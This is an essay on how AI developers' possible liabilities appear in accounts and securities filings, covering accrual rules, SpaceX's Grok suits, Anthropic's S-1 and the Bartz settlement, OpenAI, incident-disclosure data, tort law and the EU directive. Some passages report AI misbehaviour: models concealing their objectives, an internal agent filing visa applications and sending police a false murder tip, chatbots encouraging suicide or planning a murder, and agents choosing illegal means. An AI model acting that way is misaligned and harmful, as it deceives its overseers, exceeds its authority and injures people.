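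This argument is reasonable, and it also applies to AI developers. A developer that earns revenue from a risky model for 20 years without an accident has been paid partly for taking a risk, but its accounts show all of that income as profit. FASB rejected the argument for several reasons, most of which apply at least as strongly to Exposure C.

The most practical reason for leaving unlikely losses out is that companies could use reserves for them to smooth their profits. Suppose a developer earns $6 billion in a good year and $2 billion in a bad one. In the good year it deducts $2 billion for future catastrophes. In the bad year it decides that the risk has fallen and adds the $2 billion back. It reports $4 billion both times, and shareholders believe the business is much steadier than it is. Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the SEC, attacked these "cookie jar reserves" in a 1998 speech.

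A developer could easily use a reserve for an extremely rare event to adjust its reported profit. It could change its estimate of the event's annual probability from 0.5% to 0.05%, and an auditor would have little evidence with which to object, because the event will probably not happen under either estimate. To prevent this kind of adjustment, IAS 37 prohibits deliberately excessive provisions and allows a company to use a provision only for the cost it was made for.

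A further reason is that a liability is a debt to someone, and before a catastrophe there are no victims. The developer could also avoid the debt by withdrawing the model before then, though this argument is weaker for open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Even with those models, nobody has a claim until the harm occurs, so recording C's expected liability of $0.4 billion would put a debt on the balance sheet that no one could collect.

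Standard-setters also want accounts to be neutral. FASB's *Qualitative Characteristics of Accounting Information* (1980) defines neutrality as the absence of bias intended to produce a particular result or behavior. A disclosure rule for AI can be neutral even though its supporters want developers to behave more carefully, because neutrality prevents a company from distorting a figure to get a reaction but allows it to publish an honest figure that people react to. A regulator would violate neutrality by telling developers to err on the high side for safety. A shareholder who sold while the liability was overstated would then get too little for her shares.

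Finally, an accrual does not ensure that victims can be paid. ASC 450-20 describes accruals as a way to allocate costs between periods, with no effect on a company's cash. Recognising $0.4 billion for Exposure C would lower the developer's reported profit without setting aside any money. To have money available, the developer would need to buy insurance or keep enough assets that it could sell quickly. FASB forbids companies to call an accrual a "reserve", presumably because readers might think money had been set aside.

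FASB applied the same reasoning to insurers, who had the best case for an exception. Insurers set premiums using long records of past storms, so many people thought their future losses could be reasonably estimated. FASB replied that an insurer cannot reasonably estimate catastrophe losses over the short period its current policies cover, and owes nothing until a catastrophe happens. FASB is therefore unlikely to make an exception for AI developers, which have no record of past catastrophes.

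### Where the case is weaker

US accounting does record some unlikely losses. Lenders recognise expected losses on loans even if the borrower will probably repay. Companies that guarantee someone else's debt generally record the guarantee at fair value, which takes account of improbable events. A company would record very roughly $50 million for a $1 billion guarantee with a 5% chance of default and no recovery, but nothing for a $1 billion lawsuit it had a 5% chance of losing.

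The difference in treatment is partly justified, because C lacks the signed contract, fixed amount and default data that a loan or guarantee has. But the exceptions show that standard-setters accept expected losses when they trust the estimate, so a low probability alone is not an obstacle.

A more serious objection is that the reasons for rejecting accruals do not apply to notes. A company cannot use a note to smooth its profits, and a note does not have to present a possible future loss as an existing debt. But in 1975 FASB also decided that companies generally did not need to disclose that they were uninsured. *FASB Statement No. 5*, an article in the *Financial Analysts Journal*, called this an overreaction, because a lack of insurance can determine whether a company survives. This criticism seems right, and it applies to C, because readers of the developer's accounts would not learn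 that a single event could bankrupt it, or whether it was insured against that event.

Some objections also apply to notes. A developer could publish an arbitrary probability in a note as easily as on the balance sheet, and a plaintiff could quote the note in court as evidence that the developer knew of the danger. Deloitte's *History of Guidance on Contingencies* describes a 2010 FASB proposal for notes on some remote claims. FASB never adopted the proposal, which covered only claims that someone had already made and so would not have affected C.

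### What US securities rules add

Companies that sell shares or bonds to the public in the United States must also follow the SEC's Regulation S-K, which governs the parts of their filings outside the accounts. Three of its provisions are relevant to the developer's exposures.

Item 103 requires a company to describe material pending lawsuits, including the court, the parties, the alleged facts and what the plaintiff wants. The company must also report proceedings that it knows a government authority is considering. It can leave out routine litigation and claims for damages of no more than 10% of its current assets, meaning cash and other assets it expects to turn into cash within about a year. Similar cases count together toward that limit. Exposure A, at $100 million, would fall within the limit if the developer had current assets of at least $1 billion. The developer would probably have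 to describe Exposure B, but Item 103 would not require it to give the odds of losing.

Item 303 requires managers to discuss the company's finances in their own words, including known uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect. Deloitte notes that this includes contingent liabilities that could affect the company's liquidity, its ability to pay its bills on time. The developer should explain how it would pay $4 billion if it lost Exposure B. Managers who put the chance of C at 0.5% a year could fairly conclude that it was not reasonably likely and leave it out. They might still have to discuss it indirectly, for instance if insurers stopped covering catastrophic harm and the company's costs rose as a result.

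Item 105, which requires companies to describe material risk factors, is the only one of the three requirements under which the developer would normally have to mention C. It has no minimum probability, so even a very unlikely catastrophe can qualify, but the developer can comply without giving any figures.

Private companies are exempt from all three. In the United States they generally don't have to publish accounts either, though some countries, such as the United Kingdom, require them to file accounts on a public register. A private American developer's lenders and investors may receive accounts that show Exposure A and describe Exposure B, but its customers and the people its models might injure have no right to see them.

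## What AI developers report now

SpaceX, which owns xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, first sold shares to the public in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, followed that autumn. To do so, each had to publish audited accounts and a long description of its risks. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have reported to the SEC for years. OpenAI's accounts are known only in outline.

### SpaceX and the Grok lawsuits

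At the end of 2025, SpaceX had accrued $530 million for litigation losses that it considered probable and could reasonably estimate. That was about 2.8% of its $18.7 billion revenue for the year. The accrual covers the whole group, including xAI, rockets, satellite internet and the social network X, and SpaceX does not break it down by business or lawsuit. The balance sheet combines it with other items in two broader lines, so the $530 million figure appears only in the notes.

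Readers cannot tell what the $530 million total consists of. In 2025 a Texas jury awarded $105 million against Twitter (now X) for infringing a patent, and the court added $67 million in interest. In December the European Commission fined X and related parties €120 million for breaking EU rules on online platforms. SpaceX is contesting both decisions. The total could include both amounts, one of them or neither, depending on how strong SpaceX's grounds for appeal are.

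The lawsuits most relevant to AI began on 23 January 2026, when a plaintiff filed a proposed class action in California over Grok's image features, which allegedly let people make and spread sexualized images of women and children without consent. A second proposed class action followed on 16 March, and the city of Baltimore sued on 24 March. The class-action plaintiffs seek compensation and punitive damages, among other things, and Baltimore seeks statutory penalties, a court order or both.

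All three cases began after the balance-sheet date, and SpaceX does not say whether any of the $530 million relates to Grok. Some of it could in principle, because the loss from any images Grok produced before 31 December would belong to 2025. SpaceX already knew about the suits when it completed its accounts on 30 March 2026.

SpaceX reports that it cannot currently estimate the possible loss, or a range, for anything outside the accrual. It also says that a loss is reasonably possible in some of its cases and could be material, but it does not name those cases. Accounting rules allow this. By contrast, the invented developer's note on Exposure B, its large lawsuit, gave a range of $1 billion to $4 billion. For the Grok cases, SpaceX gives the courts, filing dates and allegations, but no estimate of the loss.

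They can sometimes calculate one themselves, though the result may be of little use. A Dutch foundation is suing X's companies over data that mobile apps collected. It claims to represent 11 million people and wants €250 to €2,500 for each:

11 million × €250 = €2.75 billion

11 million × €2,500 = €27.5 billion

The upper figure is larger than SpaceX's revenue for 2025. But in February 2026 an Amsterdam court refused to let the case proceed as a class action, so neither figure is a sensible estimate of the loss. SpaceX was probably right not to publish the totals, but it could have given its own estimate if it had one.

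SpaceX has also promised to compensate customers, suppliers and others for certain losses, such as those from intellectual property claims. Some of these promises have no cap. SpaceX reports that it cannot determine the most it might have to pay, and it has accrued nothing because it considers payment either improbable or impossible to estimate. Its past payments were not material. The European approach of publishing the face value of every guarantee would not work for the uncapped promises, because they have no face value.

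In its quarterly report of August 2026, SpaceX listed a litigation accrual of $354 million, a third less than at the end of 2025. The total does not show whether SpaceX had paid some claims or lowered its estimates. The accrual fell while the Grok suits were pending, so a reader who treated it as a measure of AI risk would have wrongly concluded that the risk had fallen. The accrual is also small next to SpaceX's cash, which the company's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the third quarter gives as $51.3 billion. In the same report, SpaceX cautions that its discussion of risks "is not an indication that any such risks have occurred", so readers cannot tell from the warnings whether an accident has happened.

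### Anthropic's warnings about catastrophe

A company must file a Form S-1 with the SEC before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) appeared on 26 October. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026) reports that nearly a third of the filing's 335 pages describe risks. The length by itself means little, since companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News.

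In its S-1, Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). It says that autonomous models could do harm at scale without human intervention, and that people could misuse its models for cyberattacks or to cause greater harm using biology. It also warns that it may become less able to measure whether its models pursue the goals it intends, because they are getting better at concealing their objectives.

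Anthropic writes that no single insurer, and potentially not even "the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity to cover the cost of such an event. It adds that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. These passages give no probability and no figure for the harm or for insurers' capacity. An investor learns that the loss could exceed any available insurance, but cannot tell whether Anthropic has in mind $10 billion or $10 trillion.

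Readers disagree about how frank the warnings in Anthropic's S-1 are. Nolan calls them perhaps the wildest that any company going public has made. In a long review, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger, and says it wants to sound as much like a normal business as possible. Both have a point, since the warnings are extraordinary by other companies' standards but milder than what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said in public. He has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

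Recording that figure in the accounts as a liability probably wouldn't help. If AI destroyed humanity, nobody would be left to sue, so the expected liability from that outcome is zero. Only catastrophes that leave claimants and working courts matter for a developer's accounts, and in those cases victims can recover no more than the developer can pay. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion. If Anthropic caused $400 billion of harm, as in Exposure C, that money would cover about a third of the losses, even if victims could claim all of it ahead of other creditors.

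Anthropic also disclosed exposures of a more ordinary kind, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, has sent it an investigative demand, which requires the company to hand over information. The demand is not a claim for money, so Anthropic has nothing to accrue unless the agency later seeks a penalty or a settlement. Like SpaceX, Anthropic has also promised some parties uncapped compensation.

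Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and its stated public purpose. This duty concerns how directors make decisions and does not oblige them to estimate the harm to outsiders in the accounts.

### How the Bartz settlement became a liability

*Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case, shows how an AI company's possible debt becomes an actual one. The proposed rule would not cover the case because it concerns training data, but the accounting would be much the same for an injury caused by a deployed model.

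Authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for downloading pirated copies of their books. The downloads had already happened, so the case passed the timing test that excludes future catastrophes. Anthropic still had to judge whether it would probably lose and what it would have to pay. US copyright law allows damages of $750 per work at the low end and $150,000 at the high end if the infringement was wilful. For about 500,000 books, this gives

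500,000 × $750 = $375 million

500,000 × $150,000 = $75 billion

If Anthropic had considered a loss probable but no amount in this range more likely than another, the US rule would have required it to accrue the minimum of $375 million and describe the remaining $74.6 billion in a note. A defeat at trial could have driven Anthropic into bankruptcy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*.

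In September 2025 the parties agreed to settle for about $3,000 per book, or $1.5 billion in total. By then at the latest, the loss was probable and Anthropic could estimate it. The table shows how the US rule would treat the settlement if Anthropic had accrued nothing earlier. It leaves out interest, additional claims, tax and insurance.

| Event | Effect on profit | Liability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
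| Settlement, September 2025 | Falls by $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Payments before August 2026 | None | $0.9 billion |
| Payment of 19 August 2026 | None | $0.45 billion |
| Last payment | None | None |

The whole loss lowers profit when the company recognises it. Each later payment reduces cash and the liability by the same amount. The last $450 million that Anthropic owed to authors was due on 25 September 2027 or 30 days after a large enough fundraising, whichever came first, according to Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic's sale of shares brought the date forward, as Entangled Text reported in *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026). The earlier date did not change Anthropic's net assets, because the debt was already on its books.

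The settlement appeared in the accounts before authors were due to be paid. Their first payments, of about $2,204 per book, were scheduled for the week of 23 November 2026, more than a year after the settlement. According to Sellers, insurance did not cover the full cost, so Anthropic had to pay part of it.

Other copyright claims are at an earlier stage. Anthropic states in its S-1 that courts have not authoritatively resolved how copyright law applies to AI training, according to *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026). A company that takes this view can reasonably classify a loss from a new suit as less than probable and describe the suit without accruing a liability. Bartz was in the same position until the case turned against Anthropic, and a reader who relied on the balance sheet would have had little warning.

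Copyright claims are easier to estimate than most claims over deployed models. Lawyers can count the books at issue, and the copyright statute sets a range of damages for each. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the developer usually doesn't know how many people followed it, and no statute sets standard damages for the resulting injuries.

### OpenAI's unpublished accounts

*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron rather than the SEC, and that the *Financial Times* verified them. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and a net loss of $60.4 billion. Close to half of the costs were payments to Microsoft.

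These totals don't show what OpenAI has accrued for legal claims. An accrual the size of SpaceX's, $530 million, would have been only 1.6% of OpenAI's costs. If OpenAI discloses whether it considers a loss in a particular lawsuit probable, reasonably possible or remote, it would do so in the notes to its financial statements.

OpenAI does not have to publish the notes to its financial statements while it is private. If it plans to sell shares to the public, the SEC lets it submit a draft S-1 confidentially for staff review. It would have to publish the filing at least 15 days before it started marketing the shares. If it dropped the plan before then, the public might never see the draft.

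This gap matters because OpenAI's products feature in many reported incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues link OpenAI to more AI incidents than any company that reports to the SEC except Alphabet, Google's parent. They left OpenAI out of their comparison of incidents with filings because it had no filings.

### Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and the 1,901 incidents

Allmendinger and colleagues' comparison of AI incidents with company filings is the best evidence on what Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft disclose about harm from AI. It covers 9,001 incidents from three public databases, from January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved filed an annual report before the incident and another regular report after it.

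They used two language models to sort the incidents and the relevant passages in the companies' risk factors into the same 24 types of risk. The main model agreed closely with a human coder on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. They then checked whether a company had mentioned that type of risk before the incident and whether it mentioned it in its next report.

In 44.5% of incidents, companies mentioned the type of risk involved both before and after the incident. In 5.2% they mentioned it only afterwards, and in 50% they mentioned it at neither time. In November 2024, for example, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, which matched a type of risk that Alphabet had disclosed. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithm cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, and Alphabet's risk factors did not mention that type of risk before or after.

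The three companies have similar records. In the table, "social harms" means damage to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power.

| Company | System failures disclosed beforehand | Social harms disclosed beforehand | Incidents not disclosed beforehand but disclosed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 66% | 0% | 12% |
| Meta | 61% | 4% | 6% |
| Microsoft | 60% | 0% | 19% |

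A company that lists many risks will match some incidents by chance, which can raise the percentages in the first column. To test this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within the same year. Across all companies, chance alone would have matched 54% of system failures, compared with the actual 62%, so companies may have shown less foresight about these failures than the table suggests. For social harms, chance would have matched 29%, compared with the actual 1%, so chance cannot explain the low match rate.

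Companies also rarely add information about a risk to their warnings after an incident. In 845 cases, a company disclosed the relevant type of risk both before and after the incident. The wording stayed the same in 378 of these cases, and in another 368 it changed without adding anything about the risk. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 of all 1,901 cases. In January 2026, for example, Meta added a warning about problems with AI agents without acknowledging that such a problem had already occurred.

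Alphabet, Meta and Snap leave the risks from unsafe chatbot use largely undisclosed, although these risks are especially relevant to liability for deployed models. Tesla, by contrast, had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents, mostly because it warned of accidents involving its driver-assistance features. One possible reason for the difference is that a harmful chatbot conversation, however serious for the user, may be too small relative to Alphabet's revenue to matter to a reasonable investor. If so, the same accident could appear in a small developer's filing but not in a large one's.

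Disclosure has become more common. In 2022, companies did not mention the relevant type of risk either before or after 68% of incidents. That share fell to 26% in the first half of 2026. This measure is generous, because almost half of the valid matches between incidents and disclosures rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole, which an investor could not use to estimate anything.

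The study has other limits. Incident databases depend on news reports, so they miss harm that no journalist noticed and contain more incidents at large companies in English-speaking countries. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company that reports to the SEC. The researchers looked for risk types only in the risk factors, which are outside the audited accounts, so a company could describe a lawsuit in the notes to its accounts, as SpaceX does with the Grok suits, and still count as not having disclosed the risk. The results are good evidence about warnings but weak evidence about accruals and legal notes.

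### Which risks carry a number

| Risk | Example | What readers can find |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that a company has settled or expects to lose | Bartz, SpaceX's accrual | An amount, sometimes merged with unrelated claims |
| Pending lawsuits with an open outcome | The Grok suits | A description without an amount |
| Uncapped promises of compensation | SpaceX, Anthropic | A description without an amount |
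| Catastrophe caused by a model | Anthropic's S-1 | A general warning |
| Harm spread across society | Turkish news sites | Almost nothing |
| Claims against developers that do not file accounts | OpenAI | Lawsuits on public record, but not the company's estimates |

Companies report an amount for a claim once most of the uncertainty is gone, which is too late for an investor who wants early warning. The $1.5 billion settlement in Bartz v. Anthropic, for example, became certain only when investors could no longer act on it.

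Some of the missing figures would be easy to provide. SpaceX must have assessed its lawsuits individually to arrive at $530 million, so it could presumably report how much of the total concerns AI products. But it could legitimately object that, with only a few Grok suits pending, plaintiffs could use even a subtotal to work out what it expected to pay. A figure for catastrophe liability would not raise this problem, because no one has sued over a catastrophe yet, but SpaceX and Anthropic would have far less evidence to base it on.

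Other figures may be missing because the developer owes nothing for the harm. Allmendinger and colleagues could not rule this out without data on costs.

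## Which harms would become the developer's debt

A developer owes money for a harm only if an injured person has a legal ground for a claim and can prove that the model caused the injury. Even then, victims are paid only if the developer has the money. Much of the harm therefore goes uncompensated. When a routine injury goes uncompensated, the usual reason is that nobody sued or that the victim could not prove the model caused it. After Exposure C, the invented developer's $400 billion catastrophe, the developer would also run out of money.

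### Injuries that lead to no claim

Some alarming events injure nobody. In October 2026 Anthropic revealed that one of its internal agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent left fields blank, so the applications went nowhere, and that the tip ended up as spam. Governments were unhappy, but nobody seems to have suffered a loss that a court could compensate. A danger that has not yet hurt anyone is no easier to sue over. In Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, lawyers doubt that anyone could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe.

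Many injured people never claim. In the best-known measurement, which comes from medicine, Localio, Lawthers and colleagues (1991) compared New York hospital records with malpractice claims and estimated that under 2% of injuries from negligent care led to a claim. Patients often don't realise that their care was negligent, and a small injury isn't worth a lawyer's time. Both reasons also apply to injuries caused by AI models. For example, a job applicant may never learn that a model misread her CV.

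Suits against AI developers tend to involve very serious harm. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces a motion on eight early suits against OpenAI, five of them over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive.

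### Three grounds for a claim

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must show that the developer owed her a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable danger. The developer's own warnings may help her show that the danger was foreseeable. In *AI's existential legal crisis*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) argue that the most candid companies create the most evidence that they foresaw a harm, and they expect corporate lawyers to push for less candor. Publishing an estimate of Exposure C could therefore increase the developer's liability. The likely defence, according to VandeHei and Allen, is that a company that spoke openly about dangers and worked to reduce them behaved responsibly.

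Strict product liability requires the plaintiff to prove a defect but not carelessness. It is unclear whether US courts will apply it to language models, because courts have usually treated software as a service rather than a product, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

The leading decision so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the maker of the chatbot platform Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company argued that strict product liability did not cover its chatbot because it was software. On 21 May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. She held that the app was a product for claims that arose from its design, such as the lack of age checks, rather than from the ideas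 its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, which the US Constitution would protect.

This distinction could matter a great deal for other harms. A missing age check is clearly a design choice, but if a model gives a user a wrong drug dose, the developer can argue that the harm came from information, which US courts generally don't regard as a product. The law professor Eric Goldman expects the ruling to attract more suits. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he says that early wins could give plaintiffs false hope, or that the suits could extinguish the AI industry.

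Finally, a statute can make a developer pay. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in separate state courts, mainly alleging that it claimed ChatGPT was safe when it was not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists among the alleged harms help with violence and suicide, dangerous medical advice and the encouragement of delusions. Iowa has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders to change ChatGPT (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). OpenAI points to its parental controls and other protections for young users.

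Florida had sued OpenAI in June and British Columbia in September, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Newsroom America's *Texas Lawsuit Against OpenAI Could Serve as Template for AI Litigation* (2026) reports that Texas has sued too, but it relies on a newsletter that gives no details of the claims.

A state can generally win a penalty for a misleading statement without proving that it injured a particular person, so these suits avoid most of the difficulties that individual victims face. The size of the penalty also depends little on the harm. Arizona's consumer fraud law allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. If a court counted 10,000 misled users as 10,000 violations, the maximum would be $100 million, whether ChatGPT had hurt 5 of them or 5,000. Settlements with states can be much larger. Levy (2026) notes in *Eight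 states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Meta had earlier agreed to pay $18 billion over children's safety.

### What courts have decided

Courts have decided little about who pays. As of December 2026, no court appears to have ordered a developer to pay damages for a death or injury that its chatbot caused. In January 2026, Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle the Garcia case and several others on undisclosed terms, so no jury heard Garcia.

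In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI before one judge in San Francisco (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). That decision was procedural, as was a federal ruling in April in a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause the case because of a related suit in state court, but he refused because the state case would not resolve all the claims (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

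With so little to go on, a developer could reasonably describe most of these suits in a note and accrue nothing.

### Causation and the acts of other people

OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused the deaths. In the suit over a California teenager's suicide, it argued that the boy's misuse of the platform caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). The plaintiff has to show that the boy would probably have lived without the chatbot's influence. Saved conversations help because they show what he read and wrote, but they don't show what he would have done otherwise.

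If someone uses a model to hurt a third person, the developer has a further defence, because US courts traditionally treat another person's crime as an intervening act that ends the developer's responsibility unless the developer should have foreseen it. A woman is suing OpenAI over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which she says ChatGPT encouraged. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports a newer suit, in which ChatGPT allegedly wrote a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" for murdering her husband. If that is true, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the danger, because the user must have revealed what she wanted.

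Exposure C could easily involve such a defence, for example if a terrorist used the model to make a weapon. Even if the developer lost, it might not owe the whole sum. In some US states, each defendant pays only for its share of the fault. If a jury there assigned 20% of the fault to the developer, the developer would owe $80 billion of the $400 billion. The terrorist would owe the rest but would be unable to pay it.

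With AI agents, it can also be unclear whose act caused the harm. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The agent may choose illegal means that neither the user nor the developer intended, or hand part of the work to another company's agent. Kolt argues that existing ways of monitoring agents and enforcing their duties may fail when the agents work very quickly and their decisions are hard to interpret.

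### Damages that fall short of the harm

Damages cover only certain losses. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly expect that a major AI incident would most likely be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Such an attack might cost thousands of shops a week's sales. In most US states, the shops would have no negligence claim against the developer, because the law generally excludes financial losses unless the plaintiff also suffered injury or property damage. There are exceptions, but much of the cost of such an attack would never become anyone's liability.

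Compensation for deaths is also lower than the values governments use to measure harm. The US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at $13.7 million in 2024, while the federal fund for victims of the 11 September 2001 attacks paid families about $2 million per death on average. The department's figure is based on what people would pay to reduce a risk, whereas the fund mostly replaced lost income. An estimate of expected harm would normally use the department's method, but a court would not use it to set compensation.

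### The EU's new product liability law

European victims will soon have an easier route to compensation. From 9 December 2026, EU member states must apply the revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which covers products placed on the market after that date and replaces a 1985 directive. Software counts as a product, including an AI system that customers use over the internet. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

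Several of its provisions deal with the obstacles that American plaintiffs face:

- A court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, and presumes a defect if it refuses.
- If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link, as long as the claimant shows that it is likely.
- A third party's act does not reduce the developer's liability if a defect in the product also contributed to the damage. The misuser's crime is therefore a weaker defence than in the United States.
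- Damages cover medically recognised psychological harm, which matters for chatbots.

The 1985 directive let member states cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective items at €70 million or more. The new directive does not allow such a cap, so the tail liability of developers in Europe is likely to rise.

The directive still doesn't cover much of the harm from a catastrophe like C. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, and damage to private property or data. A hospital that lost its records in a cyberattack could not claim, nor could a factory that had to close. Developers who supply free and open-source software outside any commercial activity are exempt. A developer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states can restrict this defence. AI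 developers would probably try to use it, because they often can't explain why a model behaves as it does.

### From $2 billion of harm to $0.2 billion of liability

All of these obstacles fit into a more detailed version of the formula for expected liability:

expected liability = Σ *p*ᵢ × *q*ᵢ × min(*D*ᵢ, *A*)

Here *p* is the probability of outcome *i*, *q* is the chance that courts hold the developer liable if it happens, *D* is the damages they would award, and *A* is the assets the developer has available to pay them. "Min" means the smaller of the two amounts.

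Suppose that after Exposure C the developer would have a 50% chance of being liable, and that damages would equal the whole $400 billion of harm. The developer has net assets of $80 billion and, for now, no insurance:

0.005 × 0.5 × $80 billion = $0.2 billion a year

The expected harm is $2 billion a year, so nine-tenths of it never reaches the developer.

| Part of the expected harm | Amount per year |
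|---|---|
| The developer pays | $0.2 billion |
| Courts hold the developer liable, but it cannot pay | $0.8 billion |
| Courts do not hold the developer liable | $1.0 billion |

The 50% is an assumption, and the true figure would depend on the kind of catastrophe and the country. Because liability is capped at the developer's assets, a catastrophe ten times as bad, at $4 trillion, would raise expected harm to $20 billion a year but leave expected liability at $0.2 billion. If the developer paid out half of its net assets to shareholders, its expected liability would fall to $0.1 billion, although its model would be just as dangerous. A reader who compared two developers by expected liability alone could therefore mistake the poorer one for the safer one.

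Even $0.2 billion may be too high, because the $80 billion is the value of the developer's assets before the catastrophe. Afterwards, customers might leave, governments might ban the model, and the developer would have to sell its data centers in a bad market.

### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call someone judgment-proof if they have too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that such people take too little care and engage in too many risky activities, because others bear part of the loss they risk causing. They also have less reason to buy liability insurance, since the premiums would protect assets they don't have.

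Suppose a new safeguard would halve the probability of C, from 0.5% to 0.25% a year. This would reduce expected harm by $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected liability by only $0.1 billion. If the safeguard cost $0.3 billion a year, it would be worth the cost to society, but a developer that considered only its liability would not buy it.

Shavell also found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule. Suppose courts would certainly hold the developer liable if it lacked the safeguard and would certainly clear it otherwise. The $0.3 billion safeguard would then be worth buying, because it would remove the developer's entire expected liability of $0.4 billion a year (0.005 × $80 billion). But courts would have to know about the safeguard and recognise that reasonable developers use it, which is doubtful in a field where safety methods change every few months.

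A developer has reasons besides liability to be careful. Its managers presumably don't want to kill anyone, and a catastrophe could end the business even if courts found the developer not liable. These motives exist whether or not the developer reports its expected liability.

Character Technologies shows how ordinary claims can become too large for a small developer. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In filings quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Investors had once valued it at a billion dollars, according to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that the company is looking for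 a buyer and that Disney has agreed to pay $20 million to license its intellectual property.

In March 2026, a California jury awarded $3 million to a young woman whose depression and anxiety it blamed on Meta and Google (Allyn, *Jury holds Meta and Google liable*, 2026). Disney's payment would cover six such awards if the victims did not have to share it with other creditors. Character.AI has more than 20 million monthly users, according to a notice that a coalition of state attorneys general filed in the bankruptcy court to reserve their right to object to a sale (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

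Plaintiffs respond to this problem by suing the developer's richer partners. In the Garcia case, the judge also let the plaintiff proceed with a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies by supplying computing services fitted to its needs. A cloud provider or large investor may therefore carry part of the developer's liability, and would have to decide whether to report it too.

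### Who bears the rest

Victims at first bear the losses that the developer does not pay for. Some have health, life or property insurance, which moves part of the loss to their insurers and eventually to everyone who pays premiums.

Businesses that use AI have liability insurance, but insurers have begun to stop covering AI risks. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard forms many US insurers use, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude injuries arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. If an uninsured business cannot pay a plaintiff's claim, the plaintiff has more reason to sue the developer.

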